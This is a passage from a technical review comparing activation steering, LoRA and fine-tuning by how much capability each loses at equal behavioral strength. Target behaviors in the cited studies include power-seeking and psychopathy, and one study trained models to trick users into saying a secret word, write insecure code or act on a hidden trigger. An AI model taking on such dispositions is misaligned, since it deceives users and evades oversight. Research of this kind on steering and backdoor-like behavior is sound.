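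They also tried ranks 4 and 8, with a third of the learning rate. Averaged over all 11 tasks, including the target, the loss from LoRA on ToxicChat in the 70B model fell from 34.0 points at rank 1 to 22.9 at rank 4. The loss from ReFT in the 8B model fell further, from 22.2 points at rank 1 to 5.8 at rank 8, which was smaller than the 7.8 for CLAS and the 12.2 for the fixed coefficient. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the adapter settings. Since rank and learning rate changed together, we can't tell which one helped, and the published results don't include the refusal scores of the higher-rank models.

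Applying LoRA to only the final MLP weight of each layer may also have limited it. But with ten examples, having fewer parameters to train may have helped, so it is unclear whether this restriction biased the comparison for or against LoRA.

The amount of data mattered a great deal for behavioral strength. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 11 target tasks.

| Training completions | Qwen2.5-7B: CLAS | Qwen2.5-7B: LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B: CLAS | Llama 3.1 8B: LoRA |
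|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.5 | 71.7 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 82.7 | 87.2 |
| 450 | 89.5 | 86.6 | 86.4 | 82.1 |

In Qwen, CLAS led LoRA by 14.8 points with ten completions and by less than a point with 100. In Llama 8B, LoRA overtook CLAS at 100 completions and fell behind again at 450. The researchers didn't report side effects for the larger datasets. An operator with 100 examples therefore can't use the ten-example results to estimate how much capability a model would lose with LoRA.

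### Attention rerouting

The damage from steering also depends on where and how the vector acts. *Don't Lose Focus* studies one way this damage can arise in attention, the part of each layer that lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. In each of a layer's many parallel attention heads, the current token has a query vector q, and every token j it can attend to has a key vector kⱼ. The head computes scores q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each vector, and converts them into attention weights that add up to 1.

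Query steering adds λr to the query q, where r is the steering vector and λ is its coefficient. This changes the score of token j by λ(r·kⱼ)/√d. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same if every score changes by the same amount. They change when r has a component along the difference between two keys.

Suppose one important token has a score of 3 and five unimportant tokens have scores of 0. The important token receives e³/(e³ + 5), or 80 percent of the attention. If steering lowers only its score, by 1, its share falls to e²/(e² + 5), or 60 percent. The researchers call such shifts attention rerouting. In prompts of about 250 tokens, they found that fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80 percent of a head's attention. Steering that diverts attention from just a few tokens can therefore make a model lose track of a problem.

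Steering Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking lowered its accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 75 to 53 percent. One question stated that a pizza delivery cost $15, but the steered model replied that the cost had not been provided. It made false claims of this kind in 11 percent of its answers.

SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections) removes the parts of the steering vector r that cause the most harmful rerouting of attention. It runs the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and records how the keys of important tokens differ from those of unimportant ones. It then removes the main directions of these differences from the steering vector in the 20% of attention heads most at risk. Steering can still shift attention among the important tokens.

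On the same 100 problems and with the same coefficient, SKOP kept accuracy at 70 percent and reduced the false claims to 1 percent. The judge scored power-seeking at 2.43 for SKOP and 2.50 for ordinary query steering, compared with 1.15 for the unsteered model. This is close to a matched comparison because the behavior scores and the accuracy come from the same answers.

SKOP might have worked only by making the steering weaker. To check this, the researchers shortened the original vectors to the same length as SKOP's in each affected head. The two versions then scored almost the same on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, with 64.5 for the shortened vectors and 64.1 for SKOP. But average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4 percent with the shortened vectors and 62.6 percent with SKOP, compared with 72.9 percent without steering. Most of the capability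 loss from ordinary query steering was therefore not needed to produce the behavior.

### A matched reading of SKOP and LoRA

The researchers compared SKOP with seven other steering methods and with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-9B. The target behaviors included power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 4. They measured capability with ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. Their LoRA adapter had rank 16 and changed the query and key projections in every layer.

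The table averages the three behavior scores and the four capability scores for selected methods. CAA is contrastive activation addition. ITI adds vectors to the outputs of attention heads, and SADI scales those outputs according to the input.

| Method | Llama: behavior | Llama: capability | Gemma: behavior | Gemma: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.83 | 59.6 | 1.58 | 57.0 |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 34.2 | 1.95 | 33.9 |
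| CAA | 2.46 | 20.3 | 2.38 | 21.7 |
| ITI | 2.44 | 26.4 | 1.97 | 24.6 |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 26.6 | 2.15 | 24.8 |
| SADI | 2.43 | 45.4 | 2.13 | 41.8 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 55.5 | 2.30 | 50.0 |

On Gemma, LoRA and ITI had nearly the same average effect on behavior (1.95 and 1.97), but LoRA lowered capability by 23.1 points and ITI by 32.4. SKOP, another steering method, had a clearly stronger effect, at 2.30, and lowered capability by only 7.0 points. Whether steering lowered capability more than LoRA therefore depended on the steering method, even on the same model, behaviors and benchmarks.

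LoRA and ITI were similarly strong only when averaged across behaviors. ITI was much stronger on power-seeking (2.27 against 1.78), LoRA was much stronger on corrigibility (2.28 against 1.87), and only their wealth-seeking scores were close. The capability scores are also averages over models modified for four targets, including TruthfulQA, where LoRA raised the score by 3.3 points and ITI by 0.1. A proper comparison would match the methods' strength on each behavior and measure capability separately at each setting. Averaging doesn't explain SKOP's lead over LoRA, because SKOP scored higher on every target behavior and every capability benchmark in both models.

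The Llama results don't establish whether CAA or LoRA loses more capability at equal behavioral strength, because the two were compared at different strengths. CAA raised the behavior score by 0.63 and lowered capability by 39.3 points, while LoRA raised the behavior score by 0.47 and lowered capability by 25.3 points. LoRA's behavioral gain was about 74 percent of CAA's. If CAA's capability loss grew in proportion to its behavioral gain, CAA would lose about 29 points at LoRA's strength, more than LoRA. If the loss grew with the square of the gain, CAA would lose about 21 points, less than LoRA. The published figures don't show how the loss grows with the gain.

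### Whether LoRA had a fair test

SKOP's lead over this LoRA adapter is large, but the adapter may be a poor example of LoRA. It lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy from 75.2 to 29.0 percent. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, LoRA made models much warmer while hardly changing their GSM8K accuracy. The behaviors and data differ, but LoRA does not inevitably cause a 46-point loss. *Don't Lose Focus* describes a single LoRA configuration and reports no search for a lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint. It Describes LoRA as a reference point rather than an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.

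The adapter's placement may also have contributed to the capability loss. An adapter on the query and key projections can change the model only through attention scores, and the researchers attribute the damage from steering to disruption of those scores. An adapter on the value or MLP matrices could change behavior without altering attention scores in the same layer. The researchers did not test whether this would preserve more capability, but the theory behind SKOP gives a good reason to try it.

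SKOP also used 4,000 ordinary examples that LoRA didn't. These included 1,000 GSM8K problems, and GSM8K was one of the capability benchmarks. This overlap doesn't explain most of the result. With only instruction-following examples, SKOP still averaged 52.4 percent on the capability benchmarks while steering Llama on TruthfulQA, compared with 55.5 percent for the mixed set and 26.6 percent for ordinary query steering. But ordinary examples can also protect capabilities during fine-tuning, so giving LoRA the same 4,000 would have made the comparison fairer.

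The simpler steering methods were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the coefficient that maximized each behavior's target score, without regard to capability, and measured capability loss at that setting. They also steered every layer with CAA, whereas Raj and others steer at a single chosen layer. CAA lowered Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 14.0 percent, a much larger loss than in Raj's experiments, where a capability limit constrained the coefficient. The table therefore compares an apparently untuned adapter with simple steering methods tuned only for the target score, and neither is likely to show the smallest capability loss it could achieve.

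The Gemma figures are also less certain because ordinary query steering has two different scores for power-seeking. It scored 1.93 in the main comparison, below SKOP's 2.25, but 2.61 in a separate sensitivity test on the same model and behavior. The lower score is hard to explain if the researchers chose the coefficient with the strongest effect for the main comparison. The mismatch affects LoRA's comparison with ordinary query steering more than its comparison with SKOP, which scored the same in both tests.

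### Sample size and the judge

In the sample-size comparison on TruthfulQA, LoRA's capability scores fell steadily as the dataset grew, while SKOP's stayed stable. LoRA had a weaker behavioral effect and did more damage at every size tested, so we can conclude that this LoRA recipe damaged capability more than SKOP over that range without comparing them at equal strength.

The steady decline may come from longer training rather than from the extra data itself. A larger dataset usually means more training steps, which could have moved the adapter further from the original model. Comparing checkpoints at several learning rates, as in the studies of forgetting, would separate the effect of extra examples from that of extra training. One of those checkpoints might also have the same truthfulness score with much less damage.

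The behavior scores carry some uncertainty because a language model, GPT-4o, assigned them. On Gemma, LoRA raised the average score by only 0.37 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a small bias in the judge could matter. To check this, the researchers ran a two-choice version of TruthfulQA that needs no judge. On Llama, the unmodified model answered 72.0 percent correctly, LoRA 75.0, CAA 81.5 and SKOP 84.2, so LoRA's weaker effect there is not just a result of how GPT-4o scores answers. The differences were much smaller on Gemma, where the unmodified model answered 83.5 percent correctly, LoRA 83.9 and SKOP 86.4.

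AxBench and the CLAS study also relied on judges, though CLAS scored GSM8K and MMLU by exact match. The main comparison in all three studies tests LoRA at only one strength per task. Scaling down the trained adapters would have provided more strengths without further training. On Gemma, this would have shown how much capability LoRA loses as its behavior score rises to 1.95, and whether most of the 23-point loss comes with the last small gain in that score.

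## Experiments that vary the strength of all three methods on one scale

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of each finished vector, adapter and weight update by multiplying it by a number m. Their "local weight update" was much narrower than full fine-tuning because it retrained only the MLP's down-projection (its last matrix) in one layer of each model, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The LoRA adapter changed the same matrix, and the vector acted on the residual stream at the same layer. The tasks were the two-way personality test (for psychopathy), open questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench.

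### Preference and utility from two losses

For each prompt, Xu and colleagues take a matched pair of written answers, A₊ with the target behavior and A₋ without it. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, A₊ might praise the food and A₋ complain about it. The loss of an answer is L = −ln P(A), where P(A) is the probability the model assigns to it. They assume that each probability is a product:

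P(A₊) = P(u) × P(pref₊)

P(A₋) = P(u) × P(pref₋)

P(u) is the probability that the model does the task properly, and both answers share it. The preference factors describe the model's leaning toward or away from the behavior, and they add up to 1. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(u) and leaves the preference log-odds:

ln[P(A₊)/P(A₋)] = L₋ − L₊

Adding the equations gives P(u) = P(A₊) + P(A₋), so the utility log-odds are

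ln[(e^(−L₊) + e^(−L₋)) / (1 − e^(−L₊) − e^(−L₋))]

Here is an invented example with very short answers:

| m | P(A₊) | P(A₋) | L₊ | L₋ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 | −1.10 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2.41 | 4.61 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

At m = 1, probability has moved from the complaint to the praise, and utility is unchanged. At m = 3, the praise is nine times as likely as the complaint, but 90 percent of the probability is on texts outside the pair, so utility drops.

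### What the utility score leaves out

The assumption that preference and utility are independent can't be tested with these data, because any two probabilities a and b are consistent with it. If we set P(u) = a + b and P(pref₊) = a/(a + b), then P(u)P(pref₊) = a and P(u)(1 − P(pref₊)) = b. The assumption that could be wrong is that a + b measures how useful the model's answers are.

Measured utility may fall even when the model's answers stay useful. Suppose that at m = 0 all of the answers are useful, and half are praise and half complaints. A₊ then makes up a fifth of the praise (0.10 of 0.50), and A₋ makes up three fifths of the complaints (0.30 of 0.50). If steering turns every answer into praise and leaves the mix of praise unchanged, P(A₊) rises to 0.20 and P(A₋) falls to almost zero. Utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39, although every answer is still useful. Some behaviors also affect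 usefulness directly. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, warmer models made more factual errors, so warmth and usefulness can't be fully independent.

For long answers, the utility score is approximately −L₊ once a model clearly prefers A₊. For example, if L₊ is 100 and L₋ is 120, the preference log-odds are 20 and the utility log-odds are almost exactly −100. Imitation training minimizes L₊, so it directly improves the utility score in this range. A mean-difference vector is computed without minimizing L₊, so it lacks this advantage.

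Xu and colleagues allow the average loss per token to be used when the answers differ in length. But the two terms can then add up to 1 or more. With average losses of 0.5 and 0.6, they add up to 1.16, and the utility formula takes the logarithm of a negative number.

The measure can also miss damage that appears only when the model generates its own text, because the model predicts each token of a supplied answer from the correct tokens before it.

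### The shape of the curves

As m moves away from zero, the preference log-odds change almost linearly, then bend and finally flatten. The utility log-odds peak near m = 0, then decline gradually and level off. Xu and colleagues found these shapes for vectors, adapters and local weight updates on both models. Utility sometimes rose slightly when they moved m a little away from zero, so the unmodified model didn't always have the highest utility.

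Methods with similar curves can still lose different amounts of utility at equal behavioral strength, because a given m doesn't produce the same behavioral strength in every method. An adapter at m = 1 has the size that training produced, while a vector at m = 1 has the length the experimenter chose. Suppose that one method gains 2m units of preference and another gains m, and that both lose m² units of utility. Their curves look much alike when plotted against m. But to gain 2 units of preference, the stronger method loses 1 unit of utility (at m = 1) and the weaker one loses 4 (at m = 2). Comparing methods at equal behavioral strength requires plotting utility against preference, whereas Xu and colleagues plotted both against m.

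### The off-manifold decay model

Xu and colleagues explain the curves by assuming that a model's activations on ordinary inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of possible activations. Later layers learned to process activations near this surface. A small shift changes the behavior while keeping activations close to the surface, but a large shift moves them too far away for later layers to process reliably.

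They represent this loss of reliability with a decay factor, which for positive m is

D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)²/L]^(−p)

D is 1 where the shifted activation lies on the surface, at m = m₊, and falls on either side. L (here a width, not a loss) sets how far m can go before D drops much, and p sets how steep the drop is. Negative m has its own three constants. The predicted log-odds are

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

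utility = β′D(m) + b′

Here α measures how well the intervention lines up with the behavior, and the other letters are constants. Utility has no αm term, on the assumption that an intervention aimed at a preference doesn't directly increase or decrease usefulness.

This formula can describe quite different outcomes. The table uses m₊ = 0, L = 4, α = 1 and β = b = 0.

| m | D, p = 1 | Preference, p = 1 | D, p = ½ | Preference, p = ½ |
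|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.96 |

With p = 1, preference rises and then collapses. With p = ½, it levels off at 2.

Changing only one layer makes the theory easier to apply. On a fixed text, the input to that layer doesn't depend on m, so increasing m moves each of the layer's activations along a straight line for all three methods. This isn't generally true when an update covers many layers, because later layers receive input that earlier changes have altered. For example, if two layers in a row each multiply a number by 1 + m, together they multiply it by 1 + 2m + m². The same formula may therefore not describe full fine-tuning or an ordinary adapter that covers every layer.

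### Why a good fit doesn't prove the mechanism

The formulas fit the measurements closely. On the training pairs, most R² values (the share of variation that a curve explains) were above 0.95, and the lowest was 0.83. Direct fits to the test pairs were nearly as good, apart from a few with R² as low as 0.70. But the measured curves are smooth, and the utility formula has eight adjustable constants and the preference formula nine. Many other formulas with that many constants would probably fit just as well.

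A stricter test is to fit the constants on the training pairs and predict the test pairs with them. A negative R² means that the prediction is worse than simply guessing the average. These are the results for AxBench:

| Intervention and objective | Gemma: preference | Qwen: preference | Gemma: utility | Qwen: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local weights, imitation | −4.25 | −12.03 | 0.61 | −3.07 |
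| Local weights, preference | −1.16 | −3.82 | 0.73 | −1.15 |
| LoRA, imitation | −0.56 | −0.40 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| LoRA, preference | 0.74 | −0.13 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Vector, mean difference | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Vector, imitation | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Vector, preference | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Vector curves predicted results on new prompts fairly well, but the preference curves for local weight updates predicted them very poorly. An R² of −12.03 means the squared errors were 13 times as large as those from guessing the average. Xu and colleagues suggest that input-dependent updates are more sensitive to the choice of prompts. Overfitting may also contribute, since each concept had only 64 training pairs and a whole matrix can adapt to their particular wording. Either way, matching methods on strength requires finding each m on held-out prompts, especially for weight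 updates.

There is also a rival explanation that needs no manifold. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyze a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and is steered with a mean-difference vector. For each possible next token z, let M(z) be the average log-probability of z after texts that show the concept, minus its average log-probability after texts that don't. Steering with coefficient m multiplies the probability of z by e^(mM(z)) and rescales the total to 1. For small m, the average prediction loss then rises by about

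½m² × (variance of M)

If two next tokens are equally likely and have M = +1 and M = −1, the variance is 1, and the loss rises by 0.02 at m = 0.2 and by 0.08 at m = 0.4. The increase has no term proportional to m because the model already predicts its data as well as possible, so a small change in any direction can only make its predictions worse.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also predict that the loss stops rising at large coefficients, because transformers normalize the residual stream before computing token scores. When mv is much larger than everything else in the stream, only its direction remains after normalization, so the scores approach fixed values that no longer depend on the prompt. In tests on eleven language models with a million tokens of web text, they found the predicted U-shaped loss near zero and plateau at large coefficients. The same argument applies to a weight update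 at one layer if its shift is nonzero, but the limiting scores then still depend on the input.

So the peak near zero and the flat ends of the curves could arise without any manifold. The straight section of the preference curve isn't distinctive either, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. To test the manifold account, researchers would need to measure how far the shifted activations are from typical ones, independently of the model's answers, and check whether that distance predicts the loss of utility. They could also fit D to the utility curve and check whether the same D predicts where preference stops rising. Xu and colleagues instead give preference and utility separate decay factors, although they attribute both decays to activations leaving the same manifold.

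### The training objective

Xu and colleagues trained all three interventions with the same objectives, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the objective from that of the method. Imitation lowers the loss on answers that show the behavior. RePS, a preference objective, makes an answer with the behavior more likely relative to one without it. Their own objective, SPLIT, minimizes

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

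The first two terms keep both answers of a pair likely, which protects the utility score. The last term penalizes the model until its preference log-odds reach a chosen margin θ. With θ = 2, the penalty is 1.5γ at log-odds of 0.5 and zero at log-odds of 2 or more. Unlike plain imitation, SPLIT therefore stops strengthening the preference once the log-odds reach θ.

Xu and colleagues then had a judge model score the answers. On AxBench they report the concept score and the harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency, all out of 2. Five pairs of settings have exactly the same concept score:

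| Model | Concept score | Settings compared | Harmonic means | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.7375 | LoRA (SPLIT), vector (RePS) | 1.6362, 1.6412 | 0.005 |
| Gemma | 1.8500 | Local weights (SPLIT), vector (SPLIT) | 1.6225, 1.6475 | 0.025 |
| Gemma | 1.7750 | Local weights (RePS), LoRA (SPLIT) | 1.6362, 1.6412 | 0.005 |
| Gemma | 1.7000 | Vector (imitation), vector (RePS) | 1.4487, 1.5550 | 0.106 |
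| Qwen | 1.4875 | LoRA (imitation), LoRA (RePS) | 1.3175, 1.4013 | 0.084 |

In these pairs, the objective matters more than where the change is stored. Vectors, adapters and local weight updates differ by at most 0.025 at equal concept scores. Changing the objective within one method makes a difference of about 0.1.

Each score averages only 80 answers, eight for each of ten concepts, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars. A gap of 0.005 is a total of 0.4 points over the 80 answers. An otherwise perfect answer loses 0.5 points if one of its three marks drops from 2 to 1, so changing a single mark could reverse the order. The gap of 0.106 is a total of 8.5 points, or about four answers dropping from a perfect score to zero. That gap alone could also be due to chance, but RePS had a higher harmonic mean than imitation for all three methods on both models, by 0.06 to 0.29, which makes it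 more likely that the objective has a real effect.

On Qwen, the local weight update and the vector had similar concept scores but different harmonic means, which weakens the conclusion that storage hardly matters. Under imitation training, the local weight update had a concept score of 1.5375 and a harmonic mean of 1.1287, while the vector had 1.5750 and 1.5800. This 0.45 gap in harmonic mean is larger than any difference between imitation and RePS. Under RePS and SPLIT, the local weight update's harmonic mean on Qwen was also about 0.22 lower than the vector's, and its concept score was slightly lower. On Gemma, it did about as well as the vector. A smaller m or a lower learning rate might have helped on Qwen, but the table gives only one setting for each combination of method and objective.

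Two methods with the same average concept score can also differ in harmonic mean when neither has lost relevance or fluency. Suppose each method gives two answers, all scoring the maximum of 2 for relevance and fluency. If one method's answers both score 1 for concept, their average harmonic mean is 1.5. If the other's score 2 and 0, the average concept score is still 1, but the harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average 1. Separate scores for relevance and fluency would show whether either had dropped.

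The harmonic mean also cannot show capability loss relative to the unmodified model. Unmodified Gemma scored only 0.495 because its answers rarely mentioned the concept. The personality test and the power-seeking questions have no separate score for side effects, so the matched pairs cover ten concepts in two mid-sized models, and none tests arithmetic or factual knowledge.

The benefit of preference training also depended on the objective. Xu and colleagues tried DPO (direct preference optimization), another objective based on pairs of answers, on Gemma. On AxBench, where all three methods worked with RePS, the concept score with DPO was 0.525 for local weights, 0.550 for LoRA and 0.575 for the vector, barely above the unmodified model's 0.475. DPO hardly changed the power-seeking scores either, but it raised accuracy on the personality test from 50 percent to between 91 and 99 percent.

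### Sweeps with general benchmarks

*Steer2Edit* includes full fine-tuning and general benchmarks in its trade-off curves, both of which Xu and colleagues left out. The safety and truthfulness experiments used GSM8K, CodeMMLU (multiple-choice questions about programming) and CommonsenseQA, and the reasoning-length experiments used a slightly different set. The paper reports that full fine-tuning had a similar trade-off curve to activation steering. Fine-tuned models refused more harmful requests, but they also refused harmless ones, and Mistral's benchmark scores dropped sharply. Full fine-tuning had no clear advantage over steering for shortening written reasoning.

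These curves don't show the best that full fine-tuning can do, because the training sets were small and contained only positive examples. The rank-1 LoRA adapter hardly changed behavior in any of the three experiments, so it can't be matched with steering at a useful strength. Its small side effects are therefore not evidence of how much LoRA reduces capability.

*Steer2Edit* also gives figures for a steering sweep on Llama 2 70B, which is much larger than the models in the matched pairs. The refusal rate is an average over two sets of disguised harmful requests.

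| Steering coefficient | Refusal | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

Raising the coefficient from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusal by half a point but lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. At 2.0, refusal itself collapsed, as in the decay model with p = 1.

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) scaled a LoRA adapter and two kinds of vector meant to make Qwen3.5-4B harder to misuse. To make the adapter, they trained one on documents that illustrate Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models and another on similar documents without that content, then subtracted the second from the first. They made a gated vector, whose size varies from token to token, in the same way. For comparison, they used a fixed mean-difference vector for refusal.

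They plotted resistance to misuse against willingness to answer harmless requests. Against attacks spread over several turns, the LoRA adapter beat the refusal vector at every strength they tried. The gated vector beat the refusal vector only at its trained strength or above, where it refused more harmless requests. The adapter's lead over the refusal vector may come from its training data, about 45 million tokens per set of documents. The gated vector used the same documents, so its comparison with LoRA is fairer.

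Lowet and Kurzeja measured general capability only at the default strength. MMLU and GSM8K scores hardly changed, while coding and tool use got worse. For the gated vector, subtracting the control-trained version recovered much of that loss, so part of the damage came from training on synthetic documents rather than from the intended behavior. They didn't test full fine-tuning or measure how the coding loss grew with strength.

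A sweep also has to cover a range where the methods' behavioral strengths overlap. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning raised the expression of unwanted traits from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. Steering the original models to suppress the same traits pushed expression below 6 percent in most cases. The two methods reached no common level of the trait, so they could not be compared at equal strength. Multiplying the fine-tuned update by numbers below 1, as Xu and colleagues did with a single matrix, could have produced the levels in between.

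## Experiments that move the same behavior between vectors and weights

Researchers can also compare steering with weight updates by copying a behavior from one form to the other. They can train an adapter, record what it adds to the model's activations, and turn that record into a steering vector, or they can start with a vector and write it into the weights. Both forms then come from the same examples, so differences in training data matter less than when researchers build the two separately. They can compare how strongly each form shows the behavior and what else it changes.

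Successfully copying a behavior from a vector to weights, or from weights to a vector, shows that the second form can produce the behavior, but not that it does so with the same loss of capability. A failed attempt to copy a behavior into a vector is harder to interpret, since a better procedure might have found a vector that works. Most of the experiments below measured only the behavior. The few that also tested unrelated abilities all started from a vector.

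### Vectors extracted from adapters

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on examples that imply a fact without stating it. In one task, they trained the model to choose risky options, then tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking. In another, they trained it on the inputs and outputs of a codenamed function, then tested whether it could identify the function.

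In one experiment, researchers trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. They ran the model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of each text. Almost all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter pushed along nearly the same line in both texts.

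Wang and colleagues turned these recordings into steering vectors in two ways. They took the first principal component, which is the direction along which the recordings vary most, and they separately averaged the recordings after scaling each to length 1. In both cases, they set the vector's length to the adapter's average push along that direction. For the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well.

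Vectors trained directly matched or outperformed the adapters, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the self-description test. In the codename tasks, however, the researchers added the trained vector only at the codename, so they had chosen in advance which tokens to steer, whereas an adapter has to learn this from the examples.

Cosine similarity also ignores length, which matters for capability loss. Suppose an adapter adds 4v to tokens related to the behavior and 0.5v to all others. The cosine similarity between these shifts is 1. A steering vector that adds 4v to every token would match the adapter on the related tokens but shift the others eight times as far. If the loss grows with the square of the shift, as Wolf and colleagues argue, the loss on those other tokens would be 64 times as large as with the adapter.

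In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the extraction with rank-1 adapters on models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models to take risky bets, to write insecure code, or to trick a user into saying a secret word ("ring" or "spring"), then asked the models about their own behavior. The table gives the share of answers that showed awareness of that behavior.

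| Intervention | Risky bets | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| First principal component | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The extracted vector recovered 89 percent of the adapter's score on insecure code and at least 95 percent on the other tasks. This was an easier test than extracting a vector from a rank-64 adapter, because a rank-1 adapter writes in only one direction. Neither paper reports how much of the variation in the adapter's output the first component explains, so we can't tell how much the vector leaves out. Neither paper tested unrelated abilities.

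### Reasoning trained into vectors

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, skipped the extraction step and trained vectors with the same reinforcement learning that they used for weights. They added one vector after every layer and rewarded correct answers to math problems. For comparison, they trained all the weights in one set of runs and a rank-4 LoRA adapter in another. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for models trained and tested on the same dataset. (MATH is a harder set of problems than GSM8K.)

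| Dataset and model | Unmodified | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 44.5 | 53.7 | 51.4 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 65.3 |
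| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 24.3 | 22.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.4 | 50.8 |

The vectors recovered between 80 and 116 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues also tested each model on the dataset it hadn't trained on. Across all 16 combinations, the vectors averaged 1.5 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA averaged 0.7 points above it. LoRA beat the vectors in 13 of them, which suggests that letting the shift depend on the input helps a little.

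Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format rather than reasoning. The reward required the model to put its final answer in a box, and the near-zero starting scores suggest that two of the models rarely did so. Boxing the answer is the same for every question, so training a constant vector to produce it should be easy. The Instruct version of Llama already scored 66 percent on GSM8K before training, and with that model the vectors matched full fine-tuning exactly.

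Full fine-tuning might also have scored higher with different training settings. With the smaller general Qwen model, it scored 9.2 points below LoRA on MATH, and Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings. They tested only math, so the results show how well vectors can learn a skill but not what else the model loses.

### Image generators and new faces

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* examines the same question in image and video generators. These models start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step. Reinforcement learning had already tuned the models to produce images that people prefer, to render legible text, or to place the right objects in a scene. The researchers froze each original model and, without using the reward, adjusted a set of vectors until the model's denoising predictions matched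 those of the tuned version.

On six image models, the fitted vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 percent of the gain in reward. Averaging the difference between the two models' activations recovered only 12 to 79 percent. Vectors trained from zero with reinforcement learning on two of the rewards slightly exceeded the tuned models' gains, reaching 103.6 percent for image preference and 104.6 percent for legible text.

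It may seem odd that a constant vector can help a model write different words for different prompts. The vector is constant only where it enters the model, and attention makes its later effects depend on the input. In the image model that the researchers analyzed, an image token divides its attention between text tokens and other image tokens. If a vector δ shifts all the text keys, the odds of attending to text instead of image change by a factor of

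exp(q·δ/√d)

where q is the image token's query and d is the number of dimensions. Suppose two image tokens each give 20 percent of their attention to the text, so their odds are 0.25. If the exponent is +1 for one token and −1 for the other, the first raises its share to 40 percent and the second lowers its share to 8 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their trigger task, where a vector added at a fixed position made the model take risks only when the trigger was present.

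A further experiment tested whether the vectors and the tuned weights work through the same mechanism. It replaced the text representations that image tokens read with those of the unsteered model. When the target was legible text, the vectors kept only 20.5 percent of their gain and the tuned model kept 26.4 percent. Both therefore depend heavily on changing what image tokens read from the text.

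The side effects were also nearly the same. Tuning for image preference left 55.0 percent of the original variation in color and 51.7 percent of the diversity among images for the same prompt. The fitted vectors left 54.2 and 52.2 percent while recovering 90.8 percent of the reward gain. This is some of the closest evidence that a behavior brings the same side effects as vectors and as weight changes. But the researchers fitted these vectors to copy the tuned model, so they would probably copy its flaws too. Color and diversity also aren't unrelated capabilities, as arithmetic is for a chatbot.

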